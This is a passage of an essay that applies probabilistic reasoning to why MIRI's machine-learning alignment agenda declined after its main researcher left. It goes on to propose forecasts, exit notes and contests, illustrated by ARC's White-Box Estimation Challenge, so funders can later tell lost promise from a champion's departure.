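Her colleagues' exits are weak evidence too. Carey had joined as an assistant research fellow, a junior post with a fixed term of one or two years, so he would probably have left soon anyway. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, mentioned him in an update as a collaborator on a new project with the AI researcher Owain Evans. MIRI gave no reasons for the other departures.

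A change at the researchers' shared employer could also have affected all of them. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, published in 2021, Taylor recalled that MIRI became very secretive about its research in 2017. She disagreed with the prevailing views there on security policy and on when human-level AI would arrive. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he disputed some specific claims and recalled regular miscommunication between them before she left. None of this bears on whether the eight problems were tractable. It might help explain why people left MIRI in 2017, but not why Taylor had put AAMLS aside the previous autumn. If a shared employer makes it unsurprising that several people left together, the ratio of 1.5 for the colleagues falls to 1.

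Finally, some of the work continued. MIRI held a workshop on AAMLS in 2017 and, that December, placed most of the agenda under robust delegation. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists a post by Abram Demski on environmental goals and two by Vanessa Kosoy on quantilization, an approach to mild optimization that Taylor had helped to develop. In quantilization, an agent picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the one it rates highest. Outside MIRI, Alex Turner began his work on impact measures in 2018. Nobody took over the whole programme, but people still thought parts of it were worth working on. If this outweighs the lack of a successor, the last ratio changes from 1.2 to 1/1.2.

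The table applies these changes one after another.

| Ratios used | Odds for lost promise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 7.2 to 1 | 88% |
| Taylor's reasons cut to 1.2 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| Forecasts also cut to 1.5 | 2.2 to 1 | 68% |
| Continued work on parts of the agenda also counted as 1/1.2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Colleagues' exits also cut to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Someone who accepts all these points ends up undecided. To conclude that departure was probably the cause, they would need a prior reason to favour it or a stronger fact than any of these. The starting odds matter about as much as the largest ratios. Someone who began by thinking departure three times as likely as lost promise, and used the ratios that gave 81%, would end at 59% for lost promise.

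The change to the forecasts is the hardest to dispute, because MIRI explained that they depended partly on researcher hours. The other two changes are more debatable. With all three, lost promise is the better explanation by about two to one, though this estimate is too rough to state more precisely than to the nearest ten percentage points.

#### An explanation missing from the calculation

The percentages above cover only two possible causes, lost promise and Taylor's departure. But MIRI was changing direction in 2017 and had begun new research, much of it unpublished, that it was very excited about. It also found this research much easier to hire for than agent foundations, because recruits didn't need to share its research taste as closely. The people and attention that AAMLS needed may have gone to something better, even if the eight problems were as promising as ever.

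This would explain why Soares expected fewer public results overall and why MIRI didn't use its record income to rebuild the AAMLS team, but it explains Taylor's stated reasons less well. Suppose all three explanations were equally likely to begin with, and the new research makes the evidence half as probable as lost promise does. Lost promise, the new research and the champion's departure are then in the proportion 4.3 to 2.2 to 1, and the probability of lost promise drops from 81% to about 58%. The drop comes entirely from adding another explanation, since the ratios in the earlier table haven't changed.

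#### Whether the problems were hopeless

Even if lost promise is the right explanation, it explains only why MIRI cut the work back. MIRI's researchers judged the problems by how well they could be handled with mathematics, and Taylor thought many of them didn't suit a purely theoretical approach. She would probably have made slow progress even if she had worked on nothing else, but someone who liked experiments might have got further.

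Turner made progress on impact measures, at least in simulated environments. A funder who took MIRI's forecasts in 2017 as a reason to reject all eight problems would have ruled out funding this work a year before he began it.

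## Recording evidence before a champion leaves

Estimates of the probability that MIRI's machine-learning agenda declined through loss of promise ranged from 50% to 88%, largely because nobody had recorded the facts that would have shown why it declined. Researchers, their employers and their funders can avoid this uncertainty by keeping a few records while the champion is still working on the agenda.

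### What to write down

#### Dated forecasts

Dated forecasts show whether confidence fell before or after the champion left, as Turner's published credences did for impact measures. Each researcher should write down a probability of success before seeing anyone else's and give a copy to someone outside the team. They should also record how many hours they expect to spend, because MIRI's progress forecasts combined the difficulty of the problems with the time available to work on them.

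It helps to ask for two probabilities, one if the champion stays and one if the champion leaves. Suppose a colleague answers 20% and 5%. If they still say 5% after the departure, they haven't lost faith in the research. If they had answered 20% and 18% and now say 5%, something has changed their mind, perhaps the departure itself.

Forecasts become unreliable when researchers write them for donors, because anyone who needs a grant has a reason to sound hopeful. A funder can reduce this bias by agreeing not to see researchers' private forecasts until the grant has ended. Long-range forecasts are also nearly impossible to score. If someone gives an agenda a 10% chance of success and it fails, the failure is what they expected. Ten one-year milestones at 70% each are more useful, because about seven should succeed if the forecasts are accurate.

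#### Results that would justify stopping

If researchers say in advance which result would make them stop, we can later check whether that result came before the champion left. If it did, lost promise is a good explanation for the decline. If it never came, we should look harder at the champion's other reasons for leaving.

The most common fault in these records is vagueness. Mike Winer admits in his June 2026 overview for ARC that its researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of describing the structure that training adds to a network and using it to improve their estimates. He wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This is unusually candid, but it sets no deadline, so a supporter could call any failure temporary. An invented example of a prediction others could check is "by June 2027, one method will predict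 the error rates of small networks trained on three different tasks more accurately than random testing does with the same amount of computation".

Researchers can also change the categories before anyone scores them, as MIRI did when it merged several research areas into one. Sometimes the old categories no longer make sense, but the team should still score the old goals before replacing them.

#### A ranked list of open problems

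A list of problems with next steps helps to show whether anyone else could have continued. Winer's overview comes close to one:

| Problem | State in June 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how networks with random weights behave | ARC's methods beat random testing in some cases | Extend them to other kinds of network |
| Using the structure that training adds | No non-trivial example fully understood | Find toy examples in simple models of computation |
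| Handling real-world data | A set of bounded questions that ARC has hardly begun | Separate out parts that academics could do |
| Defining the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, in Winer's view | Find people who understand both ARC's methods and alignment |

Winer didn't rank these problems by importance. The second is probably the most important, because every AI system that people worry about has been trained. Without a ranking, a successor can make progress on the easy problems in a long list while the most important one stays blocked.

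The other danger is that only the champion understands the list. To check, the team can give it to an outsider for an afternoon and ask them to explain the next step on the most important problem.

#### An exit note

An exit note should keep reasons about the agenda apart from reasons about the employer, the champion's personal life and other opportunities. Useful questions include:

- When did you start to withdraw, and when did you last do substantial work on the agenda?
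- What have you learned about the problems since your last forecast?
- Would you have stayed with better results, a different manager or more money?
- Who could continue, and what do they still need from you?
- What should people not conclude from your leaving?

Few people answer the last question unless asked. When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. A departing champion could say just as explicitly whether leaving is a criticism of the agenda.

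Exit notes can be as guarded as exit interviews, and a champion who is already committed to a new project may be too hard on the old one. It might help if the champion wrote two notes, a public one and a franker one that an outside person keeps sealed for two years. Readers can check both against the earlier forecasts.

### What ARC's forecasts could show

In August 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which he defined fairly precisely. ARC would need to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that random tests can't. He also thought that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

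He separated two assumptions behind the plan. He thought it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable. If he later loses confidence, he can say which assumption failed.

"Significant" is less precise. With a number in its place, we could calculate how encouraging it would be if ARC reached August 2027 without finding that its approach fails. If 20% of failures would have shown up by then, the chance of success should rise only from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12%. If half would have shown up, it should rise to 18%, and if 80% would have, to 36%.

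The table shows what we could conclude in August 2027 if Christiano had left by then or was still at ARC.

| Result by August 2027 | Christiano has left | Christiano has stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC finds that the approach fails | Lost promise probably explains any decline, if ARC recorded the failure before he left | A decline would suggest that lost promise was enough by itself. If work continues, he may be sustaining a failing agenda or have found a new plan |
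| ARC can explain small trained networks | A decline would point to his departure. Continued work would show that ARC can manage without him | A decline would need another explanation, such as a lack of money |
| Neither | His reasons and his colleagues' private forecasts would matter most | His staying is only slight evidence of promise, since he expected a long shot |

The first row depends on the order of events. If Christiano left in March and ARC announced in July that the approach had failed, his absence might have caused the failure, or made his colleagues quicker to give up.

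He also said in advance that ARC would be his main focus for six months and that he might later spend more time advising governments and AI developers, so if he cuts his hours in early 2027, that will be weak evidence of lost confidence. It would help if ARC recorded those hours. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, while the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Neither description shows how much time he has left for research.

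#### When the deadline moves

Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC reflects both how hard the research is and how much time is left before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He said in an interview that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he comes to expect superintelligence sooner, he should lower his estimate even if the research is going well.

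Suppose his 10% came from a 50% chance of having enough time and a 20% chance of success given enough time. If the chance of having enough time halved, the total would fall to 5%, even though ARC's problems were no harder. The agenda would have lost promise, but the approach wouldn't necessarily have failed, and a funder who expected AI to advance more slowly could reasonably continue supporting it. Recording the two probabilities separately would show which one had fallen.

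### Testing uptake on purpose

Records can't show what a capable successor would have done, but a funder can pay to find out.

#### Funding a successor

A funder could pay a successor to work on the agenda for a year, preferably starting while the champion is still there to explain it. The funder and the successor should agree beforehand on what would count as progress. If the funder offers the same salary for work on any of several agendas, the successor's choice is also evidence of which one looks promising.

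Suppose a capable successor has a 50% chance of making progress in a year if the agenda is promising and a 10% chance if it isn't. Progress is then five times as likely if the agenda is promising, but failure is only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if it isn't, because one person may be unlucky or badly suited to the work. A second independent failure raises this ratio to about 3.2, but the second attempt doubles the cost. A single disappointing year is therefore weak evidence that the champion was right to leave.

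#### Lending the problem

An organisation can also ask another group to work on a problem. Resolution is the natural candidate for ARC's problems. It lists heuristic arguments, ARC's field, among its areas of interest, and thinks people from other parts of complexity theory may be able to resolve some of the conjectures. It also wants to remain independent so that it can speak out if it finds only obstacles. It isn't a complete outsider, though, because Irving leads its research and has commented on ARC's work.

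A group should write down its opinion of the problem before it learns that the champion is leaving. The funder should pay for a few weeks of study and ask for a written answer, so that a refusal is informative.

#### ARC's open contest

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants receive a network's randomly chosen weights and have to estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd limits the number of arithmetic operations, so faster computers don't help, and bases the final ranking on networks no entrant has seen. Entrants may analyse the weights, run the network on random inputs, or both.

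The Alignment Research Center made a testable prediction in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. It strongly expected the best algorithms to be "mechanistic", meaning that they avoid random sampling entirely.

| Round | Network | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 neurons wide, 8 hidden layers | Apparently variants of ARC's own method, combined with learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 wide, 32 hidden layers | Mostly variations of sampling |
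| Phase 2 | 1,024 wide, 16 hidden layers | Submissions closed on 17 October, and a participant gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners |

Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge did not go as ARC had predicted. ARC knew that its methods worked poorly on deep networks, and had quadrupled the number of layers to leave room for improvement. But entrants mostly improved sampling instead. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers then made the network wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

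The change makes success in Phase 2 weaker evidence for ARC's approach, although the organisers were open about it and had always said that the network might change between rounds. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with help from a language model, compared a simple calculation from the weights with plain sampling. The two were about equally accurate on networks of the Phase 1 size, but at a width of 1,024 the calculation was more accurate up to at least 48 layers. Beating plain sampling with 16 layers would therefore be no surprise, though beating the much better sampling methods that entrants developed would be more impressive.

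AIcrowd did better at handling changes to how it counts computation. In *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, it promised to re-evaluate every earlier submission after any major change, so that scores would stay comparable.

The contest attracted outsiders to ARC's methods. According to jamesrahenry, one team's new version of ARC's calculation cut the error at the last layer by 77%, although a carefully arranged form of sampling was still about eight times as accurate. Other entrants used calculations from the weights to correct their samples. These people had no jobs at ARC to protect, but they were competing for $150,000 in prizes across the two phases. Some also used language models for much of the work, so entering took less effort and is a weaker sign of interest. It would be more informative to see who is still working on the problem six months after the prizes are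 paid.

The published methods may not be the best ones. The earlier edition of *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions an entrant who checked 1,405 submissions and found 864 that beat their own, nearly all without a public explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offers a prize for the best algorithmic idea, but its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods and let ARC choose the winner, so a win for a mechanistic method won't be independent evidence that such methods are best.

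Even a clear defeat would not refute the theory behind the contest, because *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), states the matching sampling principle roughly as a claim that a suitable mechanistic method exists, and entrants may have failed to find it. An organiser told a reader that if no adequate algorithm exists for random networks, ARC wants to learn this soon and give up on the project. ARC could make the contest a better test by saying how many failed attempts, on what size of network, would persuade it that none exists.

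### Costs and the risk of stopping too early

If three researchers each spend one day a quarter on the written records, that takes only about 2% of their time, or 12 of their roughly 660 combined working days a year. Tests of uptake take much more time and money. A successor needs a salary and the champion's time, and a contest needs prizes, software and people to catch cheats.

Some tests that could justify stopping also take little computing time. One entrant in ARC's contest replaced a single quantity in a working estimator with its true value, which nobody would normally know, and measured the improvement. If even the true value helped too little, there was no point in estimating that quantity better. jamesrahenry reports that the entrant ruled out 54 families of methods this way, with about 15 minutes of computing for each.

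The more serious objection is that deadlines and forecasts suit mature research but could end exploratory work too early. For example, when ARC's plan was still vague in early 2025, a funder with a strict deadline might have ended the agenda months before work on its new goal began to produce results.

The danger comes mostly from stopping automatically after a missed milestone. Suppose a promising agenda has a 30% chance of missing its milestone each year through bad luck. If the funder stops after the first miss, the agenda has a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of surviving three years. If the funder stops only after two misses in a row, the chance is 85%. The second rule also means funding hopeless agendas for longer, which may be worth the money when a success would be very valuable.

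To help explain a later decline, a team can write down what would lower its confidence in the agenda and review the plan if that happens. It doesn't have to stop work or give the funder a right to end the grant. Teams whose problems are still vague can record questions instead of milestones, such as "can we state this precisely by next spring?"

Written doubts can still leak, and a leaked forecast of 5% could scare off people who might have continued the work. A team of two or three may reasonably decide to share its forecasts with only one trusted outsider and publish just the list of problems.
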